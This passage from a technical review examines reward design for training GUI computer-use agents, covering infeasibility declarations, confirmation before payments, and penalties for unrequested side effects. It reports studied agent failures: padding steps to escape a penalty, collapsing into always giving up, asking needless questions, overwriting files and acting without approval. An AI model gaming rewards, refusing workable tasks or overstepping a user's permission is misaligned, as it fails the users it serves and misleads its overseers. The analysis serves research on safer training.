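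Correct declarations rose by more than 30 points in every case, while success on possible tasks fell by 0.8 to 4.6 points. Some of that fall probably comes from the agent declaring possible tasks impossible. It may also have done this on tasks it would have failed anyway, which wouldn't affect its success rate.

The prompt alone raised GPT-5 from 4.4% to 50.6% on contradictory instructions and from 1.1% to 48.4% on instructions that didn't match the screen, and its score on possible tasks didn't change. GPT-5 could evidently detect many of these conflicts but didn't act on them unless told to look for them. The prompt barely helped UI-Venus, which reached only 2.2% and 4.0%.

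I expect smaller gains outside this benchmark. Huang and colleagues calibrated the detector on 600 pairs of possible and conflicting instructions from the same dataset they tested it on. Language models wrote the conflicting versions, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize their style. The method also doesn't use reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what an agent would learn from a reward for terminating.

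### Penalties for stopping early

Some earlier GUI training discouraged stopping instead. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, worried that agents given sparse rewards would learn to quit hard tasks. Their phone agent could end a rollout by declaring success or failure, but a failed rollout of length L received

reward = −β(1 − L / L_max)

where β is the largest possible penalty and L_max is the limit of 25 steps. A rollout that failed after 5 steps lost 0.8β, one that failed after 20 lost 0.2β, and one that used all 25 lost nothing.

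This makes sense if every task is possible, and Shi and colleagues tried to ensure that. They had a language model simulate the phone in text, and kept only tasks that their untrained agent could complete in the simulation. This cut 1,251 candidate tasks to 436. The filter probably removed many hard tasks along with the impossible ones, since a task that one agent fails may still be possible.

On an impossible task, the penalty would take 0.88β from an agent that noticed the problem after three steps and correctly stopped, but nothing from one that kept tapping until the step limit. Even on possible tasks, the penalty creates a shortcut, because a failing agent can improve its reward by taking pointless extra steps. A penalty for wrong declarations that doesn't depend on episode length would avoid this.

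Training raised success on AndroidWorld from 22.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 31.5% to 44.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the scores were 23.5% and 35.5%. The plain reward lacked both the penalty for early failure and the bonus for quick success, so the penalty may have contributed little to the difference. Shi and colleagues did not test the agent on impossible tasks, so the results do not show how often it correctly declares a task impossible.

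### Teaching an action that the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more likely to declare a task infeasible only if the agent does so in some rollouts. Rewarding correct declarations would have no effect on an agent like Kumar and colleagues', which never made one.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* describes the same obstacle with a different action, done(), which ends a completed task. On a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, a 35-billion-parameter agent sometimes placed the right order, then continued and placed another. At the points where it should have stopped, it gave each token of done() an average probability of about one in a million. The researchers combined GRPO with imitation of a stronger model's choice at those points, and found that the reward alone could not teach the action.

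After training, the agent stopped correctly on 97% of held-out screens, averaged over five runs, up from 0% before. The same project was much less successful at teaching the agent to click in a particular place, averaging 53% and 71% on two tasks. A fixed action seems easy to teach, which probably also makes it easy to overuse, since the agent can take it on any screen.

The 97% doesn't rule out overuse of done(), because the test included only screens where the stronger model recommended stopping. The researchers suggest accepting done() in deployment only when the stronger model confirms that the task is complete. The same rule could apply to the infeasibility action, with a read-only check like Kumar and colleagues' to confirm that the task can't be done. The 97% also doesn't measure success on whole tasks. The project's clearest gain in whole-task success, from 0 of 15 attempts to 8 of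 20, came from teaching the agent to type a note on a copy of LinkedIn.

### Training on possible and impossible steps together

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, come closer to training a GUI agent on a mix of possible and impossible tasks. They took single steps from recorded phone tasks and turned some into "traps" by covering part of the screen, altering its content or changing the goal, so that the original action no longer made sense. The agent should then go back, return to the home screen or terminate. It learned first by imitation and then by GRPO, with a reward for matching the reference action and for acting consistently with its stated reasoning.

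| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Success on traps | Success on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| Imitation | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| Trained without trap examples | 16.8% | 67.1% |

Most of the improvement on traps came from imitation. Including traps in the training data lowered performance on ordinary steps by only 1.5 points. Hu, Cheng and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning reduced missed abstentions without adding unnecessary ones. The trained agent chose the right type of action on 85.7% of ordinary steps, so it wrongly terminated on at most about 14% of them.

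The agent did much worse on ordinary steps from a dataset it hadn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on AndroidControl and tested it on AITZ, success on traps rose from 7.5% to 76.7%, but success on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 35.1%. With the datasets swapped, success on traps rose from 16.8% to 51.7%, and success on ordinary steps fell from 61.5% to 50.7%. The imitation stage caused the drop on ordinary steps, and reinforcement learning reversed a little of it.

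In both directions, the agent also chose the wrong type of action more often on ordinary steps. It might have been going back and terminating too often, but differences in how the two datasets record ordinary steps could also explain the errors. Either way, a developer who tested only on the training dataset would have missed the problem.

The experiment scored one step at a time against a reference, so it can't show whether an agent that went back would find another way to finish the task. Full rollouts would also give the agent more time to investigate before deciding.

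### Agents that learn to give up

An agent that overuses the infeasibility action can score well on impossible tasks. In *WindowsWorld*, UiPath's commercial system, running on Gemini 3 Flash, correctly declared failure on half of the 12 impossible tasks, the best result in the benchmark. But it completed only 3% of the tasks that needed one application and none of those that needed several. Li and colleagues attribute its high score on impossible tasks to a tendency to consider tasks incomplete. Gemini 3 Flash without the UiPath system got none of the impossible tasks right from screenshots alone, but its overall score was 17.1%, compared with 4.6% for UiPath.

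An agent that earns partial reward for giving up can learn to give up every time, even when the task can be done. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small neural network to navigate mazes in which it could head for a goal or take an easy path to a safe square. Reaching the goal earned 1, the safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Under GRPO, the agent soon went to the safe square every time, although every maze was solvable.

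The collapse happens because the agent rarely reaches the goal early in training, so the safe square earns more than the average rollout and GRPO reinforces going there. Once almost every rollout ends there, successes are too rare to reverse the trend. The size of the reward was hard to get right. With RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, the agent stopped using the safe square at a reward of 0.1, kept some success at 0.2, and collapsed at every value tested from 0.3 up.

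Arora and colleagues avoid this with a method called GracefulRL. If u is the reward for the fallback, which here is the safe square, they maximize

(1 − u) log P(success) + u log P(no error)

where falling back counts as no error. The logarithm gives more weight to successes when they are rare. Take eight rollouts with one success, three fallbacks and four errors, and set u to 0.4. The table shows the advantages under the ordinary reward, without dividing by σ, and under GracefulRL, without a small smoothing constant.

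| Rollout | Ordinary reward | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.725 | +0.575 |
| Fallback | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Error | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The ordinary reward encourages falling back even though one rollout succeeded, while GracefulRL slightly discourages it. If the successful rollout had been another error, GracefulRL would give each fallback a positive advantage, so the agent could still learn to fall back when it can't do a task. Neither method can learn from a group in which every rollout falls back, which may be why GracefulRL worked better with more rollouts per task.

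Language models showed the same pattern. In Minesweeper, where surviving without clearing the board counted as a fallback, RLOO with u at 0.5 collapsed to no successes and no errors. GracefulRL reached 77.4% success and 6.0% errors, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a method that gave no credit for falling back. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. The model must have declined to answer at least 73% of the problems, which may be acceptable in competition mathematics but would frustrate people using an assistant.

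These experiments didn't include GUI agents or long tasks. Unlike OSWorld's FAIL, the fallback earns a reward whether or not the task is possible, so nobody has to label impossible tasks, but the agent learns to admit that it probably can't do the task rather than to recognize that nobody could. This difference matters because users may give up on a task they hear is impossible, but might do it by hand if they hear that the agent got stuck. It would therefore make sense to give GUI agents separate actions for reporting impossibility and admitting failure, with full reward for a correct report of impossibility and a smaller reward for admitting failure. The smaller reward could cause the same collapse as in the mazes, so a developer would need to track how often the agent admits failure on tasks it used to complete.

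## Penalizing consequential actions taken without confirmation

An agent that can finish a task may still need the user's permission for some steps, mainly consequential actions, which are costly or hard to undo, such as paying, sending, deleting or publishing. Suppose a user asks for more printer ink. One agent fills the cart, shows the user the total and pays once they agree, while another pays straight away. The shop's database ends up with the same paid order either way, so a checker that reads it gives both agents a reward of 1. With a speed bonus like the one in *MobileRL*, the agent that asked would earn less, because asking took an extra step.

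*EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include ambiguous requests, has a similar problem because an agent can pick the right item by luck without asking a clarifying question. The paper manually reviews 78 successful runs to check whether the agent had enough information to identify the item before choosing it.

A training grader can also evaluate the whole rollout. Kang and colleagues multiply the task completion score by a safety score, which drops to 0 if a forbidden event occurs at any step. They check after every step because an agent could trigger a hazard and then restore the original state. Their forbidden events include typing into a phishing page, and a developer could add "paid without approval" to the list. However, they used this check to filter demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning only on tasks without added hazards, so their results don't show how such a penalty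 affects reinforcement learning.

### What counts as a confirmation

A strict definition of confirmation is the user's approval of one specific action, given after the agent has settled the details and before it acts. If any question counts, an agent can satisfy a confirmation requirement by asking "Shall I continue?"

The confirmation question should describe the action and its terms, such as paying $48 for two black cartridges, delivered to the user's home. It should also include anything the agent has learned that might change the user's answer. A screenshot with the payment button highlighted wouldn't work for blind users. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, had to build a screen-reader interface before eight blind users could test a desktop agent, because existing agents often require visual monitoring.

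Asking for confirmation too early is of little use, because the agent may discover the problem later. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 desktop tasks with harmless instructions, where the danger appears during the work. For example, a document that the user wants forwarded might contain confidential credentials. A user asked at the start whether to forward it would probably say yes. On 73% of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs. Models' safety behavior mostly appeared in the first few steps and rarely returned later.

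An approval should cover only the action it describes, and only once. If the user approves a $48 purchase and the total rises to $55 on the last page, the agent needs to ask again. It also needs to ask before retrying a payment that may already have gone through.

Users sometimes give approval in the instruction itself. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of web agents from Microsoft, sorts tasks by whether the user has authorized the irreversible step, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal information. A request to book a particular room for particular dates doesn't authorize the booking, so the agent should fill in every page and ask before submitting. If the user supplies everything a form needs and says to submit it, the agent should do so without pausing.

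### What the environment needs

The agent needs an action that pauses the rollout and returns the user's answer. *VeriOS* (2025), a GUI agent, has such an action but can't ask again at the same step once the user has replied. This prevents endless questioning but also rules out a follow-up when the reply is unclear.

The environment also needs labels for consequential actions. Kang and colleagues point out that a tool's name and arguments make its meaning explicit, so these labels are easier to write for agents that call tools. A click at a given pixel might open a menu or place an order. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, labels uploading a file as always irreversible, scrolling as never irreversible and clicking a button as possibly irreversible. A model judge then decides which of the uncertain actions need approval. A developer who controls the website could avoid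 some of this guesswork by labeling database events, such as a new order, regardless of how the agent caused them.

A detector can then compare each event with the approvals given so far. An order counts as unconfirmed if no earlier, unused approval has the same items, total and address.

Finally, an agent that asks for confirmation during training needs a simulated user who knows what the real user would want and can say no. Such a user is hard to build, and training with one that often answers wrongly would teach the agent not to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents with simulated users, 78% of the users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although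 the site had data for 2024. All four runs failed, while the original request succeeded without a question.

Agents also need a safe place to practice making approved payments. When Awadallah and colleagues' demonstration agent works on live websites, a model screens each question the agent asks before the simulated user answers. If the question concerns a purchase, a login or a real message, the system stops the attempt and discards it. The agent can complete such actions only on six imitation sites, whose databases reset after each attempt.

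### When asking is worthwhile

Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, H the harm if the agent takes it anyway, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

p × H > c

With H at 10 and c at 0.2, the threshold is 2%. If a payment has a 5% chance of being unwanted, asking is worthwhile because the expected harm of 0.5 exceeds c. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is 0.1, so the agent should proceed without asking. If H were 0.1, as it might be for marking an email as read, asking would never be worthwhile.

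The formula assumes that users always catch the mistake when asked. If they catch only a share d, the condition becomes

p × d × H > c

At d = 30%, the threshold rises to 6.7%, so a 5% chance no longer justifies asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, and one interviewee said it was impossible to go through them all. Needless questions therefore probably do harm beyond their immediate effect, because they make users less likely to read the questions that matter.

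The agent also has to estimate p, and it may overlook something it read several screens earlier. *SEAM* (2026) returned agents to the review page they had reached just before committing to an action, and asked them, not the user, whether to submit or stop. This reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered completion of harmless tasks by less than 3. Agents chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the warning sign was on the review page, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it earlier in an email. An agent that forgets the warning is unlikely to ask the user for confirmation, or to mention the warning if it does ask.

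### Penalties that teach the wrong habit

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount whenever the agent takes a consequential action without approval. If that amount is larger than the deduction for asking, the agent maximizes its reward by asking every time, however likely the user is to want the action. With the values above, asking about 1,000 payments that each have a 1% chance of being unwanted incurs deductions totaling 200 but prevents only 100 in expected harm. If the reward deducts nothing for questions, the agent also benefits from asking about any click the detector might count as consequential, so it could end up asking permission to open menus.

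Subtracting 0.2 for each question and 10 for each unwanted payment is better, because the expected reward then matches the formula. But GRPO can undo this if it divides by σ. For example, a group might have eight rollouts that would each earn 1 for finishing the task, with the simulated user wanting the same thing in all eight. Four ask before paying and four don't.

| | User wants the payment | User doesn't want it |
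|---|---|---|
| Reward if the agent asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward if it doesn't ask | 1 | −9 |
| Advantage of asking, without dividing by σ | −0.1 | +4.9 |
| Advantage of asking, after dividing by σ | −1 | +1 |

Without the division, the updates correctly favor asking, on average, when more than 2% of payments are unwanted. With it, a needless question counts as much as an unwanted payment, and the updates favor asking only when more than half of payments are unwanted. Failed rollouts in the group would reduce this distortion. Omitting the division, as *CUA-Gym* does for other reasons, avoids the distortion.

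The mix of training tasks also affects how often the agent asks for confirmation. If simulated users object to half of all payments, the agent will learn to expect objections and may ask too often when real users rarely object.

If a simulated user always says yes, the agent can earn full reward by asking and then acting regardless of the answer, and nothing in training teaches it to ask informative questions. The logs then contain an approval before every payment, even though the answers don't affect what the agent does. If the user sometimes refuses and the reward depends on respecting the refusal, an agent that ignores the answer loses reward.

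### Training tool-using agents to verify

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained language models to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and verify sensitive ones, such as deleting a directory. Their agents call tools in a text environment and don't operate GUIs. When the agent asks for verification, a simulated user answers yes or no at random. On a sensitive request, the agent earns reward only if it asks and then follows the answer. Asking about a benign request earns nothing, which discourages needless questions.

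If each confirmation request randomly received a yes or no with equal probability, an agent that asked but always went ahead would earn about half as much reward as one that obeyed the answer. But the answer wouldn't depend on the question, so an agent that described the wrong directory would be just as likely to get a yes. A simulated user who compared the question with the original request would also give the agent a reason to describe the action accurately.

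The table shows scores before and after training. Some versions also learned to handle malicious tool outputs. BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, measures how accurately models call tools for ordinary requests.

| Model | Training | Sensitive requests | BFCL | BFCL-Live | Researchers' own utility test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 0 | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 7B | User requests | 98.9 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
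| 7B | User requests and tool outputs | 97.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14B | None | 0 | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B | User requests | 99.7 | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
| 14B | User requests and tool outputs | 86.2 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

The training clearly taught the models to handle sensitive requests like those in the test. Sha and colleagues also conclude that it preserved general ability, but this is hard to reconcile with the larger model's drop of 27 to 28 points on BFCL. That model's scores rose on their own utility test, so it may have learned to do well mainly on tasks that resemble its training. Needless questions could explain part of the drop on BFCL, but they don't report how often the model asked them. The models also learned to execute, refuse and verify in the same training, so the results don't isolate the effect of learning to verify.

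### Phone and web agents that ask

In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this kind of reinforcement learning in a GUI. They gave a phone agent an action for asking the user questions and trained it on 975 screens where it should ask, such as logins, payments and file deletions, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The agent learned first by imitation and then by GRPO, which rewarded it for matching a reference action at each step. If it asked needlessly or failed to ask when it should have, it lost the reward for choosing the right type of action. When the right action was to ask, part of the reward depended on how closely the agent's wording matched a reference question.

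The agent was tested on 190 instructions designed to require the user's help. About 200 people also rated their satisfaction with each version from 0 to 5.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correct questions at the right time | Task success | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.10 |
| Imitation | 27.9% | 2.2% | 1.45 |
| GRPO | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

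GRPO alone barely taught the agent to ask, probably because the untrained model rarely asked. After imitation training, the agent asked more often, but a manual review found that it often sought confirmation when the user wanted it to proceed. Ai and colleagues credit GRPO with curbing these needless questions, but they don't report how often the agent asked them before or after GRPO. Even the best version missed or mistimed 47% of the questions it should have asked. It completed about 15 of the 190 tasks, compared with 11 for GRPO alone, so the difference could be noise.

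Microsoft's Fara agents learned from demonstrations without reinforcement learning. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes training an agent to stop at "critical points", before steps such as purchases and bookings. In a test on copies of popular websites, it stopped in time on 19 of 23 tasks. In two of the four misses it marked an email as read, and in another it liked a post, as the user had asked. Only the fourth, in which it published a post without confirmation, seems serious. The test is a poor measure of needless stops, since an agent that gave up immediately on every task would apparently have scored 23 out of 23. On benchmarks of ordinary web tasks, Fara-7B succeeded on 73.5% of WebVoyager and 34.1% of Online-Mind2Web.

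The later Fara-1.5 agents ask for approval and then finish the task. Awadallah and colleagues discarded any demonstration that crossed a critical point without approval. They report that all three sizes of Fara-1.5 stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B. The 9-billion-parameter version also succeeded on 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, so greater capability doesn't seem to have made the agent less cautious. In those benchmark runs, however, every question the agent asked received the same instruction to continue without crossing a critical point. The success rates therefore don't show how well the agent acts on a real approval or refusal.

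Too much training on stopping can reduce task success. When Kang and colleagues replaced demonstrations of avoiding a hazard and continuing the task with more examples of refusal, success on OSWorld fell from 49.7% to 43.2%. The agent's rate of avoiding harm barely changed.

### Missed and needless questions

General-purpose agents already adjust somewhat to whether the user wants to review an action first. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted a review and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. They therefore missed at least 22% of the reviews users wanted and asked a needless question in up to 16% of the other cases. Of all 609 questions, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, though some of these may have been useful, since a confirmation repeats known details.

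Phone agents in *iPrefBench* (2026) did worse at asking for missing information. They obtained at most 44.3% of the details that only the user could provide, and between 23% and 40% of their questions were unnecessary. Adding a separate phase for clarifying questions raised the share of details they obtained and their task success, but also increased the share of unnecessary questions.

None of these GUI studies trained the same agent with and without a penalty for unconfirmed actions, so the penalty's effect is unknown. Measuring it would require tasks where the user wants the action, tasks where they don't, and tasks where they have already approved it. Counting missed confirmations, needless questions and completed tasks separately would show whether the agent had learned when to ask or just asked more often.

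## Penalizing changes the user did not ask for

Asking for confirmation helps only if the agent notices that a step might matter, and many harmful changes happen in steps that look routine. Suppose a user asks an agent to export a spreadsheet as a CSV with the same name, and the folder already contains an older CSV with that name. The agent accepts the default location and overwrites the older file. A checker that tests only the new file's contents gives it a reward of 1. An agent that protected the older file by saving the export under another name would earn no more, and would earn 0 if the checker accepted only the requested name.

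Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built this task and 44 others for *OSGuard* to measure such side effects, meaning changes that a task neither requested nor required. Testing more conditions on the requested result doesn't catch them. SCOPE-Gen's spreadsheet checkers, for example, are designed to ignore unrelated cells. A side-effect penalty is a separate term in the reward that covers everything else that changed.

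### What to compare the result with

The simplest baseline is the state of the computer before the agent started. But computers change by themselves, for example when email arrives or an application updates. An agent measured against the starting state would lose reward for these changes and could earn more by preventing them, perhaps by disconnecting the network.

Another baseline is the state the computer would have reached if the agent had done nothing, which a developer can approximate by running a second copy of the computer without an agent. This creates a different problem, because the agent may undo what the user wanted. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel a scheduled job that would have deleted some old photos. Without the agent, the photos would be gone, so their survival counts as a change. The agent could cancel the job, earn its reward, and then delete the photos to avoid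 the penalty.

Researchers worked on both problems in small simulated worlds before today's GUI agents existed. Relative reachability (Krakovna et al., 2018) penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation (Turner et al.) penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Comparing one step at a time removes the incentive to delete the photos, because once the agent has cancelled the job, doing nothing leaves them in place. However, the agent also gets no credit for repairing damage it did earlier, because that damage is now part of the baseline.

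Both measures work without a list of forbidden changes, but they require an estimate of what the agent could still do from each state, which is hard to compute for a real desktop. GUI researchers instead compare files, settings and records directly. They can define a side effect as any difference between the final state and the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, except for changes the task requested or required. Under this definition, preserving the photos in the photo example is not a side effect, because the user asked for it.

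A change can be "required" even if the instruction doesn't mention it. For example, LibreOffice creates a small lock file while a document is open, and the file remains if the rollout ends before the document closes. Any agent that opened the document would have caused this, so the lock file isn't a side effect. A script that the agent wrote for itself and left in the temporary folder is a side effect by this definition, but its penalty should be close to zero.

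Application logs are similar, because browser histories and lists of recent files record whatever route the agent took. A detector can usually ignore new entries but shouldn't ignore deleted ones. Sometimes a log is the only evidence of a problem. In one OSGuard task, the agent has to copy the path of a file called secret.docx without reading the file. The researchers record the file's last access time beforehand to check whether the agent opened it.

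Some tasks require a change that the agent later reverses, such as unlocking a protected sheet, editing a cell and locking the sheet again. The definition handles these correctly because it considers only the final state. It also ignores a file that the agent deletes and then restores from the trash, which does little harm. But it misses harm that remains outside the computer. If the agent emails a file to a stranger and then deletes the sent message, the mailbox looks untouched, but the stranger still has the file. The definition should therefore also count any event that affects anyone or anything outside the computer as a side effect, whatever the agent does afterwards.

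Agents should still have a reason to repair damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one, with the harm repaired where possible. A reward could refund part of the penalty when the agent does this. The refund must be smaller than the penalty, or the agent could earn reward by breaking things and fixing them.

### Three kinds of detector

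*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone and stores everything the agent can alter as structured data. After each rollout, a program compares this data with the starting state and reports any change outside the task's expected outcome. OSGuard checks only particular things that the researchers expected agents to damage, such as the contents of the older CSV or the permissions on a folder. These narrower checks raise fewer false alarms, but they miss damage that nobody anticipated.

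A program can also run after every step, like Kang and colleagues' check for forbidden events.

A model judge can check a rollout for side effects in a separate pass. Rosset and colleagues added such a pass to the Universal Verifier because no rubric written in advance can list everything that might go wrong. It looks for unrequested actions that have lasting effects and that the rubric hasn't already penalized. In their example, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent put the part in a shopping cart.

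| Detector | Lasting damage nobody anticipated | Damage the agent later reversed | Damage that never appears on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the full final state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check for listed events after every step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's separate pass | Often | If the screenshots or actions show it | Rarely |

The final-state comparison misses reversed damage because it uses only the first and last states. Two rollouts that end in the same state get the same verdict, even if one of them emailed a stranger. An environment can detect such actions by keeping a history that the agent can't edit, such as a mail server's record of every message sent.

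Running a full comparison after every step would cover the first two columns of the table and show which action caused each change. This seems practical in MobileGym, where saving a snapshot takes milliseconds. However, the list of permitted changes would also have to include temporary steps like unlocking the sheet.

All three detectors work only if the environment contains something the agent could damage. If a phone's clock app contains only the alarm that the user wants deleted, an agent that deletes every alarm will appear to have done the task perfectly. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* gives another reason to keep unrelated records. Agents that trained with most of them removed completed 47.3% to 49.7% of test tasks in the full environment, compared with 51.6% for an agent that trained with all of them. Differences this small could be noise, but removing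 the records didn't improve performance.

### How often agents cause side effects

Wu and colleagues tested nine agents on ordinary phone tasks and found unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of episodes. Stronger agents didn't consistently cause them less often. Open-source GUI agents with similar task completion rates (12.9% to 15.4%) caused unexpected changes in 7.6% to 14.1% of episodes. Some of these changes may be harmless, since the comparison counts anything outside the expected outcome.

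The Universal Verifier found far fewer side effects on the web, between 0.2 and 2 per 100 rollouts. Many web tasks only involve looking something up, so an agent has less to damage, but the verifier may also miss changes that the screenshots don't show. Rosset and colleagues don't report how accurate the side-effect pass is by itself.

OSGuard tests agents on tasks where an easy way of doing the task has a harmful side effect and a safe way is also available. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan started from 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They kept the instructions but changed what was on the computer. For a request to clear the browser's YouTube history, they added two pages to the history from other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. For a request to upload the changes in a code project, they put a file containing a secret key in the project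 folder.

The agent reached the stated goal in all 45 altered tasks, but it did so unsafely in 37.8% of them. A reward based only on the original success criteria would therefore have been 1 on every task.

The researchers then added a guardrail, a second model that reviews each action and can block it. With the best of the four guardrails they tested, unsafe completion fell only to 33.3%, and safe success stayed at 62.2%. The guardrail made one harmful run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. In a separate test on single actions, it classified 79.9% of actions correctly overall, but only 50% of those from the altered tasks. It received only the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, so it could easily miss a danger shown on an earlier screen.

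The researchers designed every task to tempt the agent, so the 37.8% doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The figure also has a standard error of about 7 points. At least four of the tasks mainly test whether the agent's own result is right rather than whether it causes harm, including one where the spreadsheet already contains a wrong total. In another, the agent has to copy a file into three folders, one of which holds a different file with the same name. OSGuard treats overwriting that file as unsafe, but some users would expect a copy to replace it.

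### Subtracting a penalty or multiplying by safety

Once a detector has found a side effect, the reward has to account for it. Let C be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let H be 1 if it caused a harmful side effect. One option is to subtract a penalty λ:

R = C − λH

Another is to multiply completion by safety, as Kang and colleagues do:

R = C × (1 − H)

The table shows the resulting rewards, with two sizes of penalty.

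| Outcome | Penalty of 0.3 | Multiplication | Penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful completion | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Harmful failure | −0.3 | 0 | −1.5 |

With a penalty of 0.3, an agent that overwrites the user's file while finishing the task still gets a higher reward than one that leaves the file alone and fails. In a group of four harmful completions and four safe failures, GRPO gives each harmful completion an advantage of +0.35 (without dividing by σ), which reinforces the harm. This can still happen when some rollouts finish the task safely. If two finish safely, four finish harmfully and two fail safely, each harmful completion gets an advantage of +0.1.

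Multiplication removes that reward for harm, but it gives harmful completions and safe failures the same score. All eight rollouts in the first group would earn 0, and the agent would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, an agent that safely finished half the task would earn 0.5, while one that finished all of it harmfully would still earn 0. On tasks where the safe rollouts achieve nothing, both kinds would still score 0.

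A penalty larger than the completion reward ranks the three main outcomes correctly. With a penalty of 1.5, safe completion earns 1, safe failure earns 0 and harmful completion earns −0.5. In the first group, each safe failure therefore gets +0.25 and each harmful completion gets −0.25.

Minor side effects deserve smaller penalties. Most users would rather have a finished report and a stray folder than neither, so a penalty of 0.3 or less is reasonable for the folder. The penalty should exceed 1 only if the user would have preferred the task left undone. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 1.5, a legitimate success that the detector wrongly flags receives less reward than a failure, so the largest penalties are best kept for events the detector can identify reliably.

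The Universal Verifier uses both approaches. A side effect almost always makes the outcome score a failure, as it would under a multiplicative penalty, but takes only some points off the process score, depending on its severity.

### Agents that avoid harm by doing nothing

A penalty above 1 can create a new shortcut, which is to do nothing. With a penalty of 1.5, an agent that completes a share q of its attempts and causes harm in a share h of them has an expected reward of q − 1.5h per attempt, while doing nothing earns 0. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time and causes harm 25% of the time would average −0.075 per attempt, so it would earn more by doing nothing. That may be the right choice for such an agent on a user's computer, but in training it would keep the agent from getting the practice it needs to improve.

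No published study appears to have trained a GUI agent with a side-effect penalty and measured the result. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) trains a large computer-use model on a reward between 0 and 1, based on the state of the environment after the rollout ends. This reward gives credit to any valid route, but it can penalize a side effect only if the task's reward function checks for it and the final state still shows it.

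The closest evidence comes from agents that type commands. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small language models with rules that a program checks at every action. If an action breaks a rule, for example by deleting a database, the penalty applies directly to that action. The agent also receives the usual reward for completing the task and a small reward for following certain rules, such as checking a required condition before acting.

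On command-line tasks from TerminalBench, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode with an ordinary outcome reward to 0.66 with the penalty. The agent also ran more productive commands, about 13 per episode instead of 4, so the drop wasn't due to inactivity. The penalty's effect on task success is unclear because the 4-billion-parameter model rarely succeeded either way. Its success rate was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it. The difference has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the penalty might have had no effect or eliminated most of the agent's successes. In simpler simulated tasks, the penalty brought violations close to zero while success rates stayed high.

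When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. GRPO can cause a milder form of this problem even when the task reward and the penalty are both present. If all eight rollouts of a hard task fail, they differ only in their penalties, so the update reinforces the failures that broke no rules, including any in which the agent gave up at once. Li and Shi found that training was reliable only when they also rewarded compliant actions and started the agent with a few demonstrations of following the rules. They also reduced these penalties and rewards once the agent complied consistently. If rewards for good habits, such as reading a file before changing it, stay in place, the agent can pursue them for their own sake, which limits how well it does the task.

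The rules covered specific actions the researchers had identified in advance. An agent trained this way might still damage things that no rule covers, and has an incentive to do so if that makes the task easier.

### Training on paired ordinary and hazardous tasks

Kang and colleagues trained a GUI agent, SCOPE, to avoid hazards, though mostly by showing it examples. They made a hazardous version of each ordinary desktop task, with the same goal and checker, using five types of hazard. Each version could still be completed safely.

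| Hazard | What the researchers added | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A fake dialog drawn over the screenshot | Clicking inside it |
| Misleading text | A fake message or suggestion drawn over the screenshot | Clicking the text or its target |
| Phishing page | A copy of the official website, already open | Clicking or typing in the page |
| Stray credentials | A test password and an unrelated login page | Typing in the login fields or submitting them |
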